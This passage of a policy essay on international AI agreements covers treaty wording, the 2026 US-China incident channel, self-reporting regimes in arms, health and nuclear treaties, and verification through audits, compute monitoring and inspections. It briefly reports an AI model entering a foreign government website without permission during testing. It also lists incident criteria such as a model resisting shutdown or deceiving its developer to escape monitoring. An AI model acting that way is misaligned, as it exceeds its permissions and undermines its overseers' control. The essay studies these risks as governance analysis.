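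Cooperation can hold even if some uncertainty about the threshold remains. If the possible thresholds cover a range of W chips, one more chip is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 cost when W is less than about 16. A group that knows the threshold lies between 145 and 155 should therefore behave much like one that knows it exactly, while a range of 135 to 165 is too wide to sustain cooperation. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a sharp divide of this kind.

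Uncertainty about the damage had far less effect. In another version of the 2012 experiment, players knew the threshold but knew only that a catastrophe would cost each of them between €10 and €20, and they still cooperated. This suggests that governments can cooperate on an AI agreement while disagreeing about how bad a disaster would be, provided they agree on roughly where the danger starts. The disagreements over AI measurements described earlier are about where the danger starts.

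The experiment's subjects were students playing for a few euros, so it is weak evidence about governments, which can negotiate for years and punish one another. A vague text is also different from an unknown danger, because drafters can write an exact number into a treaty even if nobody knows where the danger lies. An exact number removes the dispute about when the duty begins, but it doesn't restore the incentive that the known threshold created in the experiment, because each government knows that going slightly over the written limit may do no harm. An exact limit chosen under uncertainty therefore needs inspection and a penalty. A vague limit has the same weak incentive, and the Parties also can't agree on who has crossed it.

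### Firm and flexible wording in the same agreement

Negotiators often hope that a vague duty will achieve part of what a firm one would. This is hard to test because governments tend to use vague wording for duties they dislike. If they then neglect those duties, the cause could be the wording or the dislike.

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram, 2016) examines an agreement that largely avoids this problem, the Paris Principles of 1991, which describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution, such as a commission or an ombudsman. Governments had almost no opportunity to weaken the controversial parts, so the firmness of each provision did not simply reflect how much they objected to it. Some safeguards are firm, while others are optional or hedged. For example, an institution "may be authorized" to hear complaints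 from individuals.

Linos and Pegram recorded whether each of 107 national institutions had 22 such safeguards. The wording had large effects even though the principles were not legally binding. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states either ignored or went back on the safeguards that were worded flexibly.

The result suggests that vaguely worded commitments may get no action at all. A government may put its effort into the firm commitments, cite them as proof of good faith and drop the rest. This is a particular danger in agreements that include authoritarian states, such as any AI agreement with China.

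Firm wording might achieve less where compliance is secret or expensive. Anyone can read the law that sets up a human rights institution, and creating one costs little compared with holding back a valuable AI model. Still, the study suggests that negotiators who can win firm wording for only a few duties should choose the most important ones, since parties may not act on the flexible ones.

### What the 2026 AI texts require

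Governments produced or proposed several statements on AI in the second half of 2026. For each one, the table shows what event, if any, would trigger an obligation, who would have to act, and what they would have to do.

| Text | Event | Who must act | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel (September) | An AI "incident", with no public definition | Presumably the government whose country's model is involved | Notify the other government swiftly, in the American account |
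| US-China statement on military AI (November) | A "major" military action | Both governments | Involve a human, to an unspecified degree |
| G20 Carolina Principles (September) | A government decides to write new rules | That government | Aim to limit them to new problems |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | None yet | Not settled | Not settled |

#### The incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish an AI communication channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes it in one sentence, which states that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), covers "AI-related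 incidents". The two terms probably refer to the same systems. If their meanings ever diverge, an official could argue that an ordinary model's misbehaviour was an AI incident but not a superintelligence incident.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly which incidents count, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

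A recent case shows why the definition matters. During internal training and testing in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Under the September wording, the United States could just as easily decide to tell China about this as not. Entering a foreign government's system sounds serious, but the model did little apparent harm and the system was not Chinese.

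*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers better examples of when to call. They include a malfunction in an autonomous AI system, the theft of a leading model by a group that then spreads it around the world, and a hijacked AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. The two governments could turn examples like these into a duty by borrowing the structure of the health regulations:

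> A Party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed or operated in its territory has met at least two of these conditions:
>
> 1. it entered a computer system without the owner's permission;
> 2. it kept operating after its operator tried to stop it;
> 3. it affected a system in another country;
> 4. it did something that the other Party could mistake for an attack by a government.

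The Australian incident meets the first and third conditions, so the United States would have to report it to China. The United States might well object to discussing an ally's security with China. If the third condition were worded "in the other Party's territory", the clause would not cover this incident, but it also would not cover an attack on a network both countries depend on. Drafters have to make such choices in advance because the time limit starts running before anyone has time to negotiate. Each Party would also need a domestic law that requires developers to report incidents to its government.

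The channel still has some value as it stands, because officials who already know one another's names and numbers can ask a question quickly, even if nobody has a duty to answer. But when an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call, although the two militaries had a telephone link. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on older arrangements, including a US-China consultation agreement on safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The AI dialogue has begun to meet the first condition, since the September agreement set the next exchange for November.

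#### Human control of military decisions

The November statement comes mainly from Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, and his wording shifted within one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

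Bessent's three phrases describe different duties. An AI system that reroutes a fuel convoy makes a military decision, but it doesn't launch a major operation. A system that picks each target after a human has launched the operation satisfies the last version but may breach the first. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". That phrase is broader than any of Bessent's, and the reported sentence does not mention armed forces.

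"Involved" is the weakest word. If an AI system proposes 300 targets and an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes, a human was involved but had only two seconds for each target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Neither side could tell whether the other had broken it without access to the other's command systems.

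In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on narrower wording, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could verify this commitment either, but it is clear which decision it covers, so generals in both countries can tell whether a proposed system would violate it.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change in tone from September, when he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. So far this is only an agreement to agree, and an observer could not say what either leader would have to do to break it.

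#### The Carolina Principles

Ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting in Chapel Hill. Every member supported them, including China and Russia, and leaders are due to adopt them in December 2026, Business Standard reports. The principles are not binding. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* introduces its list of actions with "We aim to", and the ministers' accompanying G20 statement refers to "sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles. A government could act consistently with both phrases without changing anything.

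The principles mainly encourage research, investment and adoption. The passage closest to a conditional duty concerns regulation. *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reports that the ministers aim to focus any new rules on "novel considerations" that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address. This passage applies only when a government decides to regulate, and it restrains the regulator. No accident, test result or dangerous ability would trigger action under it.

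Opponents of a national law can still quote vague wording against it. A minister who proposes mandatory safety tests, for example, may have to explain why existing law isn't enough. The principles also discourage new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard. But they allow a government to act on new dangers, since an AI agent that attacks computers on its own initiative is surely a novel consideration. After the meeting, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, supported more innovation but said that attacks by rogue models would require governments to coordinate closely.

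#### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal has no text to test yet. Of the four guardrails that 10 Downing Street has set out, openness about risks and independent checks would be the easiest to turn into duties. Openness needs a list of reportable events, a recipient and a deadline. Independent checks need a list of models, a qualified tester and a deadline for the test. Human control and public benefit are harder because each describes a lasting condition, and no single event would show that a government had failed to maintain it.

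Britain will need support from many of the governments that endorsed the Carolina Principles, and "independent checks" may revive the argument about new regulators. Britain could avoid part of that argument by letting each country use an existing institute or accredited private auditors. If the negotiators settle for "appropriate independent checks", countries with a strong institute will carry on as before and the rest will be free to decide that no checks are appropriate.

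### When vagueness is worth accepting

The main defence of vague wording is that it secures a first agreement, which gives officials a reason to keep meeting. Diplomats call deliberately vague wording "constructive ambiguity". In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, without saying whether it agreed. The wording helped the two countries build relations while their dispute over Taiwan continued.

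That ambiguity worked because the two governments wanted to set a question aside, and the sentence did not have to make anyone act by a particular time. An AI safety agreement has to make people act when a model becomes dangerous. If officials have relied on two incompatible readings of it, they will discover the disagreement during an emergency.

David Manheim, who followed the pandemic treaty negotiations for five years, argues that a campaign for an AI treaty does not need to know the exact rules in advance, because countries with clear and largely shared goals end up with strong treaties. He thinks what matters is whether the countries face a common risk that requires action and whether they can verify and enforce an agreement.

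Manheim contrasts the pandemic treaty with nuclear arms control. After Covid-19, governments agreed that they needed a pandemic treaty but wanted it for different reasons, including fairer access to vaccines, stronger supply chains and animal health. The resulting agreement contained general aims with few real commitments and left each country in control of its own health policy. With nuclear weapons, most governments shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war. They disagreed about how to do it, but they kept returning to the problem and produced separate treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of arsenals. He thinks AI could follow the nuclear path, with the shared goal that nobody builds superintelligence until people are sure it is safe.

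The contrast is persuasive about what happens when governments share no goal. The nuclear record gives less support to the idea that a shared goal is enough. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons but disagreed about whether international control should come before or after the Americans gave up their bombs. Two decades passed before they agreed on a treaty against proliferation. Manheim acknowledges that the world was lucky nuclear weapons developed slowly in those years. AI negotiators cannot count on similar luck if the abilities of leading models keep doubling within months.

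Washington and Moscow wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and that part of the treaty has inspectors and deadlines. They did not share the other countries' wish for early disarmament, and Article VI, which covers disarmament, has remained vague for more than fifty years. It stayed vague through repeated review conferences because the states that would have had to act preferred it that way.

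The partial test ban of 1963 suggests a better compromise. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, rather than promising "appropriate restraint" in all testing. Each government therefore knew exactly what it had given up. An AI agreement could likewise cover only models that help people make biological weapons, and leave out the speed of AI research.

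The 2026 texts don't yet establish that the United States and China share Manheim's goal. Both countries endorse human control, but Trump said in September that he did not want to "open up" American AI to China because the United States was ahead. The meaning of "superintelligence" is also unsettled. Manheim means a future system far beyond human ability, while the US government now uses "super intelligence" for the AI that already exists. If a treaty banned unsafe superintelligence, the duty would start years earlier under the US government's definition than under Manheim's.

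If negotiators can get only a vague clause, they can reduce the harm by attaching a deadline and a default. The US-China channel could begin with only the word "incident", provided both governments agreed to define it by 1 June 2027. If they missed the date, a short list of examples already annexed to the agreement would become the definition, so a government that preferred the vague version couldn't keep it by delaying.

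## Self-reports and how they are checked

Once the Parties to an AI agreement all understand a duty, they have to check whether each of them is carrying it out. In most treaties, the first evidence comes from the government concerned. In the Northland example, one Party with a large AI industry never reported a trigger. It may be that none of its models could break into a grid, that its institute never tested them, or that the institute tested them and withheld the results. A report of "no triggers this year" is consistent with all three.

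A more detailed reporting form would make inaction harder to hide. If every Party has to list each model it tested, with the date and the number of attempts and successes, an institute that tested nothing must leave the form blank or invent results. Inventing them is risky because a journalist, a former employee or a rival's intelligence service may be able to contradict a specific claim. Self-reports are therefore most informative about things that leave records, such as laws, budgets, staff, tests and orders to companies.

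Self-reports are least informative about whatever a government has decided to hide. The Soviet Union began submitting yearly reports on its biological laboratories in 1987 while it ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

### Why a government might report honestly

Suppose a government knows that one of its developers released a model it should have withheld. Admitting this would do the government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and demands for action. Hiding the release would do 50 units of harm if the other parties found out, and none otherwise. The government is better off hiding it only if the chance of discovery is below 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

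Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell developed a theory of self-reporting for domestic law in 1994. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, cite it for the point that people have a reason to confess if they expect a lighter penalty than they would get if someone else discovered the wrongdoing. They also give the example of the US energy regulator, which encourages companies to report their own violations and has closed many such cases without sanctions.

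A treaty can use the same idea. For example, a Party that reports its own breach within 30 days might get time and technical help to fix it, while a breach that others discover would go to a meeting of all the Parties. If this reduced the loss from admitting a breach from 10 to 5, a Party would gain by hiding it only when the chance of discovery was below 10%. But if a Party loses almost nothing by admitting a breach, it can break the rule whenever it likes and report it afterwards.

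A higher chance of discovery also encourages honesty, and inspectors don't have to check everything to achieve it. Suppose a developer has doctored 2% of its AI agents' hourly activity logs. An inspector who reads 100 logs chosen at random has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of picking at least one doctored log, although she still has to recognise it as doctored.

Some reasons for a government to report are unrelated to penalties. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a bulletin on the biological weapons talks, points out that compiling a report makes a government check whether it knows about all the relevant work in its territory and brings together ministries that do not usually discuss the subject.

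### How much oversight arms treaties have had

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, using an Uppsala University database. The last column of the table applies each level to the invented Northland clause.

| Level | What the treaty provides | What would happen to Northland's test result |
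|---|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states report | Outside experts repeat the test |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody verifies it | Northland sends the others its score |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, but no procedure binds anyone | A neighbour asks about the model, and Northland may decline to answer |
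| None | Nothing | Northland tells nobody |

The bottom level was the largest, with nearly 40% of the treaties. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Wan and colleagues did this work at a two-day research event, and they counted treaties without measuring how well states kept them. Some agreements can also manage without an inspectorate, as the partial test ban of 1963 did, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide from other countries' instruments. The decline since the 1990s is harder to dismiss. Wan and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the conditions verification needs, which they describe as mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. If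 they are right, an AI agreement signed in the next few years would probably have to start with self-reports, so it matters how well those have worked.

### Biological weapons reports that few officials read

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen it stopped in 2001. The Parties have relied instead on "confidence-building measures", a set of forms that each government is supposed to fill in every year. The six current forms cover laboratories and biodefence, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

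For decades, no more than half of the Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submitted reports in any year. The share first passed half in 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures*. One reason may be that the Parties disagree about whether reporting is required or only encouraged, since the convention itself does not require it.

Participation has improved since then. The figures below come mainly from a presentation by Daniel Feakes, head of the convention's support unit, in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

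| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parties to the convention in August 2025 | 189 |
| Reports for the record year, 2024 | 113 |
| Reports that arrived by the April deadline in 2025 | 67 |
| Parties that had reported in every one of the past six years | 63 |
| Parties that had never reported, in 2020 | 62 |
| Parties that had never reported, in August 2025 | 35 |
| Share of 2025 reports that only other Parties may read | 65% |

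Many governments seem to have failed to report because they lacked capacity. Officials told the support unit that they had too little time and too few staff, and in many countries the official responsible for reporting had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. The unit has run 55 training events since 2022, and the number of governments that had never reported fell by almost half between 2020 and 2025. The training may not explain the whole decline, but the trend suggests that many of the governments that had not reported were not trying to hide anything. For an AI agreement, the equivalent precaution is a national law requiring developers to give the government the information it needs.

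Countries submit reports, but few officials regularly read them. When Feakes's unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials at a workshop in 2024, only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 30% hardly ever did and 29% never did. Shearer and colleagues add that no body under the convention is responsible for compiling or analysing the information, and that the public could read only 31 of the 104 reports for 2023. A false statement in a report that hardly anyone reads is unlikely to be discovered, so the chance of discovery in the earlier calculation stays low.

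The officials seemed to see the problem, since 77% said they would value some kind of collective discussion of the reports. Even if the reports were discussed, the forms would not show whether a country was keeping the treaty. Feakes reminded delegates that governments had not designed them for that purpose. A country with nothing to add can tick a box marked "nothing new to declare".

The forms are also old, since governments last made major changes to them in 1991 and minor ones in 2011. A questionnaire about AI from 2011 would not cover language models. In August 2026 a working group was still discussing how to handle proposals to update the forms, including a Russian one on military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

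### Health scores that outsiders tested

Health offers a better test of accuracy because outsiders have scored some countries on the same things those countries scored themselves on. The International Health Regulations require every government to report on its ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. *Are countries’ self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?* reports that only 60 countries did so in 2014, and that many review panels called the process flawed after the Ebola epidemic.

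The Ebola epidemic had exposed large errors in countries' self-reports. In early 2015 the World Health Organization sent teams to see whether countries outside the worst-affected area could cope if Ebola arrived. *Joint External Evaluation* compares what the teams found in the Eastern Mediterranean region with what the same countries had reported. 84% of the countries had reported contingency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but the teams found such plans in only 30%. Every country had reported having a committee to coordinate its ministries, but the teams found these committees in only a quarter of the countries.

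These gaps do not prove that officials lied. The teams used a checklist for one disease, and an official may honestly tick "yes" for a committee that exists on paper but has never met. But a government relying on its neighbours' reports would have badly overestimated how ready those neighbours were.

The World Health Organization then introduced a voluntary evaluation in which outside experts score a country from 1 to 5. The early scores again looked lower than the self-reports. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* reports that 163 countries rated their own preparedness at an average of 70 out of 100 in 2017, while the average external score for 74 countries was 2.2 out of 5. The comparison is rough because the two groups of countries were different.

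*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* compares 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 countries that completed both a self-assessment and an external evaluation in the same year, between 2016 and 2023. Countries generally scored themselves higher than external evaluators did. The two scores agreed least around levels 3 and 4, probably because it is harder to judge whether a working laboratory is good enough than to tell that a country has none. In the latest editions, from 2022 and 2023, the average scores no longer differed significantly on 25 of the 28 matched indicators.

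Governments may have become more candid because they knew outsiders would soon score the same items. The questionnaires also changed over the period, so officials may have understood the later questions better. Countries volunteer for the external evaluation, so those that accept one are a poor guide to those that refuse, and the averages can match even if some governments still exaggerate. Even so, the result suggests an easy improvement for an AI agreement. Each Party's institute could score itself on a standard list, and a foreign team could score the same list in the same year. The difference would show the other Parties how far to trust that government's reports in years without a foreign evaluation.

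### Whether reporting changes what governments do

Human rights treaties allow a test of whether reporting improves conduct. Under the Convention Against Torture, each government reports every few years to a committee of ten independent experts, who question its delegation and publish their conclusions. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, found that this process is associated with less torture. They describe their study as the first systematic study of how self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights outcomes.

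Their explanation centres on domestic politics. When a government has to report, campaigners send the committee their own "shadow" reports, newspapers cover the session, and members of parliament ask ministers about the findings. In their other paper, Creamer and Simmons document four ways reporting can help across several human rights treaties: officials absorb the treaty's standards, governments learn and build their ability to comply, domestic groups mobilise, and the committees' conclusions gradually develop the law. All four take more than a year. They had found earlier that, among states that do report to the torture committee, the reports have improved in quality over time.

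The evidence is observational, so some of the association may arise because governments that are already improving are more willing to keep reporting. The mechanisms also depend on conditions that an AI agreement may lack. Victims of torture and their lawyers can write a shadow report, but few people outside a developer know what its unreleased models can do. A critical review will put little pressure on a country without a free press or an independent parliament. The reviewers in these treaties are independent experts, whereas most proposals for AI would have other governments do the reviewing.

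### Nuclear peer review, step by step

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments check each other's self-reports. This review process is the most developed model for an agreement whose duties are mostly non-quantitative, such as making "reasonably practicable" improvements to a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which provides the secretariat, calls it an "incentive" convention with a non-coercive peer review. IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* sets out the steps, and the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) gives the dates and results for the latest round.

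1. **National report.** Each government describes how it has carried out every article of the convention and what it has done about the findings from earlier meetings. Reports were due on 1 September 2025, more than seven months before the meeting.
2. **Written questions.** The other Parties read the reports and send questions, in this case by 15 December. The government concerned had until 16 March to answer.
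3. **Country group.** In April 2026 the Parties split into seven groups in Vienna, each a mixture of countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. A government presents its report to its group and answers further questions in person.
4. **Agreed findings.** The group adopts a review report on each member by consensus. It can record a "challenge" (a difficulty the country has to deal with), a "suggestion", a "good practice" that others might copy or an "area of good performance".
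5. **Follow-up.** The country has to describe its progress on the challenges and suggestions in its next national report. The next meeting is in April 2029.

The questioning is thorough. Governments submitted 5,481 written questions for the 2026 meeting and received answers to 5,246 of them on time and 156 late. The groups then recorded 164 challenges, 57 suggestions, 207 areas of good performance and 22 good practices.

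Participation was less complete. Of the 98 Parties, 87 attended, but 8 of them gave no presentation. Thirteen Parties sent no national report, and another 11, including China, sent one late. Thirty-three asked no questions. The IAEA's *Review Meeting of Convention on Nuclear Safety Identifies Shared Priorities* (2023) reports that 82 of 91 Parties participated that year, so attendance has stayed at about nine in ten.

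Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that miss a review meeting face no penalty, like governments that miss the deadline for a climate pledge. The Convention's summary names the absentees and states that Parties "are highly encouraged" to attend and take part. The presidents of earlier meetings had complained about the same problem.

The 13 missing reports matter less than they first appear to, because none of the governments that failed to submit one has a nuclear power plant. Bangladesh is more worrying, because it is building its first plant and was one of three Parties that did not answer the written questions they received. Participation in an AI agreement should also be judged by which governments report. A participation rate of 99% would mean very little if 90 governments reported and one of the two or three that host the leading developers did not.

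The process has two weaknesses that better attendance would not fix. The groups judge differently, despite checklists meant to make them consistent, so one group might record a "challenge" that another would pass over without comment. Each group also adopts its findings by consensus, so the country under review can object to wording it dislikes. The public summary gives only the total number of challenges and a few common themes. Twelve governments had published their national reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The rest go online 90 days after the meeting unless the government concerned objects.

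The IAEA says that peer review has made nuclear power safer, mainly because writing the report makes a government assess itself and because regulators learn from one another. These reasons are plausible, but they describe the review process and do not show that plants have had fewer accidents than they would have had otherwise. The process can more fairly be credited with producing thousands of specific questions, nearly all of which were answered, than with any particular improvement in safety.

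The timetable would have to change for AI. If the abilities of leading models double every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does, they would grow more than fourfold in the seven and a half months between a nuclear report and the meeting that discusses it, and about a thousandfold in the three years between meetings. Since very few countries host leading developers, the Parties could review those countries every six months, with four weeks for questions and two for answers, and review the others every few years.

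### The Hiroshima reporting framework

AI already has an international self-report, although companies fill it in and governments do not. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code after the summit that began the work. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a questionnaire that lets developers report how they apply it. The questions cover how a company:

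- identifies and evaluates risks
- manages those risks and protects its systems from theft
- informs the public about its models
- governs itself and handles incidents
- marks content that AI has produced
- invests in safety research
- promotes wider human and global interests

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and some much smaller firms. Meta and the Chinese developers did not report.

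The OECD published an analysis of the 20 reports that September. It found that organisations used several kinds of testing to evaluate risks, and that the larger technology companies generally had more developed practices. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside some of the biggest firms. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them, so these findings describe only what the companies reported.

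The framework has an advantage over the biological weapons forms because everyone answers the same questions in public. But the questions mostly concern methods, so a company can describe its testing programme at length without mentioning that a model failed. A reader of two such reports can compare the companies' procedures but cannot tell which company has the more dangerous model or the weaker safeguards. Nobody has to answer follow-up questions either, so the framework includes only the first step of the nuclear process.

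A treaty could build on it by making the report compulsory for large developers and adding questions with definite answers, such as how many models the company tested before using them internally, how many tests it stopped early, and how many times an agent entered an outside system without permission. Each government could then check the answers from its own companies and attach them to its national report.

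### Turning incident reports into state reports

Two American states are beginning to collect such facts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents.

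The California law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are valuable because internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines information on the incidents it has reviewed.

A government could draw the facts for its national report from these notices. The table shows how the lines of such a report might work.

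| Line in the national report | Source | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, by type and date | Notices that developers must file by law | Victims, including those in other countries, and employees |
| Models tested, with attempts and successes | The AI institute's records | The developer's own published results |
| Orders to withhold a model | The order itself | The developer and its customers |
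| Assessments of internal use | Developers' regular summaries | Evaluators who work inside the company |

Cross-border incidents are especially useful for checking self-reports because two governments learn about them independently. When an OpenAI model got into an Australian government website in June 2026, Australia had its own evidence of what had happened. If the United States and Australia each had to list such events, a secretariat could compare the lists and ask about any entry that appeared on only one.

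The laws have gaps that a treaty would inherit. The most serious is the narrow definition of an incident. In California, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Australian intrusion hurt nobody and would probably not have qualified. The compute threshold excludes other events, such as the attack on Hugging Face's computers.

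Another problem for a treaty is that the notices go to California and New York, while the federal government would have to write the American report. To obtain them, it would need an agreement with both states or a law of its own. It would also need a rule about what it may pass on to foreign governments. A yearly summary without developers' names would give the other Parties a count of incidents but nothing they could match with their own records.

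A rise in reported incidents may mean that a country has become more dangerous or that its developers have become more honest. The biological weapons and health reports suggest that participation and accuracy take years to improve. If, in a treaty's first years, a high count were taken as evidence of bad faith, governments would learn to report fewer incidents.

### What verification would add

Verification would replace some of the evidence a government provides about itself with evidence from other sources. Three methods have the most support for AI, but none covers everything.

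| Method | What it can establish | What it may expose | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by an AI institute | Whether a particular model passes a particular test | The model's weaknesses and the developer's methods | Whether the developer has another model it did not submit |
| Compute monitoring | Whether someone may have carried out a large undeclared training run | How much computing power a country has and what it uses it for | What the resulting model can do |
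| On-site inspection | Whether the chips, logs, staff and controls match the report | Commercial and military work in the same building | What happens at a site nobody has declared |

#### Audits

An audit by a foreign institute or a joint team would be the AI equivalent of the external health evaluation. The auditors would repeat the home institute's test on the same model and compare the scores. Their findings would depend on how much the developer let them see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR's evaluators found most informative, and a government is likely to be even more protective when the auditors work for a rival state.

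#### Compute monitoring

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how compute monitoring might work between the United States and China. Each government would declare any training run above an agreed size before it began. Laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare narrowly specified records with lists of chips and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if they did not match. The agreement would only require each side to give warning of a run, which is easier to accept than a cap.

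Suppose a country declares 500,000 chips, but its records account for the work of only 440,000 of them over 90 days. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations took about 32,000 chips 90 days, so the other 60,000 could have carried out a run of almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations. They may also have been broken, idle or in transit, so the secretariat has to ask the country what happened to them.

Better algorithms make it harder to keep track of the chips that matter. If training became six times more efficient in a year, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 5,300, or roughly 1% of the country's stock. Ordinary breakdowns could easily account for a discrepancy that small. Daley therefore considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term but not permanently.

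#### Inspections

Inspectors can settle some questions that monitoring raises. Under a 1987 missile treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that who inspects depends largely on how many states are involved. Two-state treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, partly because hundreds of states cannot easily arrange to inspect one another.

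They propose a new organisation for a treaty among many states. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns. It would send inspectors when it saw something unusual or when a Party asked, and would also make routine visits to the most important sites. Recruiting inspectors would be difficult. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, by the proposal's estimate, while senior engineers who work on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

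Their most original suggestion is that unusual computing patterns should automatically trigger an inspection. In earlier treaties, one state usually had to accuse another, and governments tended not to accuse states with powerful protectors. An automatic trigger removes the need for an accuser, but it would have to be very accurate. If a network monitored 500 honest data centres and each had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any month, inspectors would face about 60 false alarms a year. If one more site were cheating and set off one alarm that year, only about 1 in 61 alarms would be genuine. Inspectors would need a simple first check, such as requesting the site's records, before visiting.

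#### Secrets and residual doubt

The access that reassures one side can also help it spy on the other. To confirm that a training run stayed below the agreed size, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This could show how quickly the country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even bare statements that each run was within the limit could, over a year, reveal the timing of the laboratory's experiments. The inspected government also has to worry that better AI systems could later infer more from stored data.

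Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. For example, a chip could produce a cryptographic proof that a run stayed under the limit without disclosing what the run was for. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of such other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is still "conjecture" whether the approach can work for thousands of chips against the resources of a hostile state.

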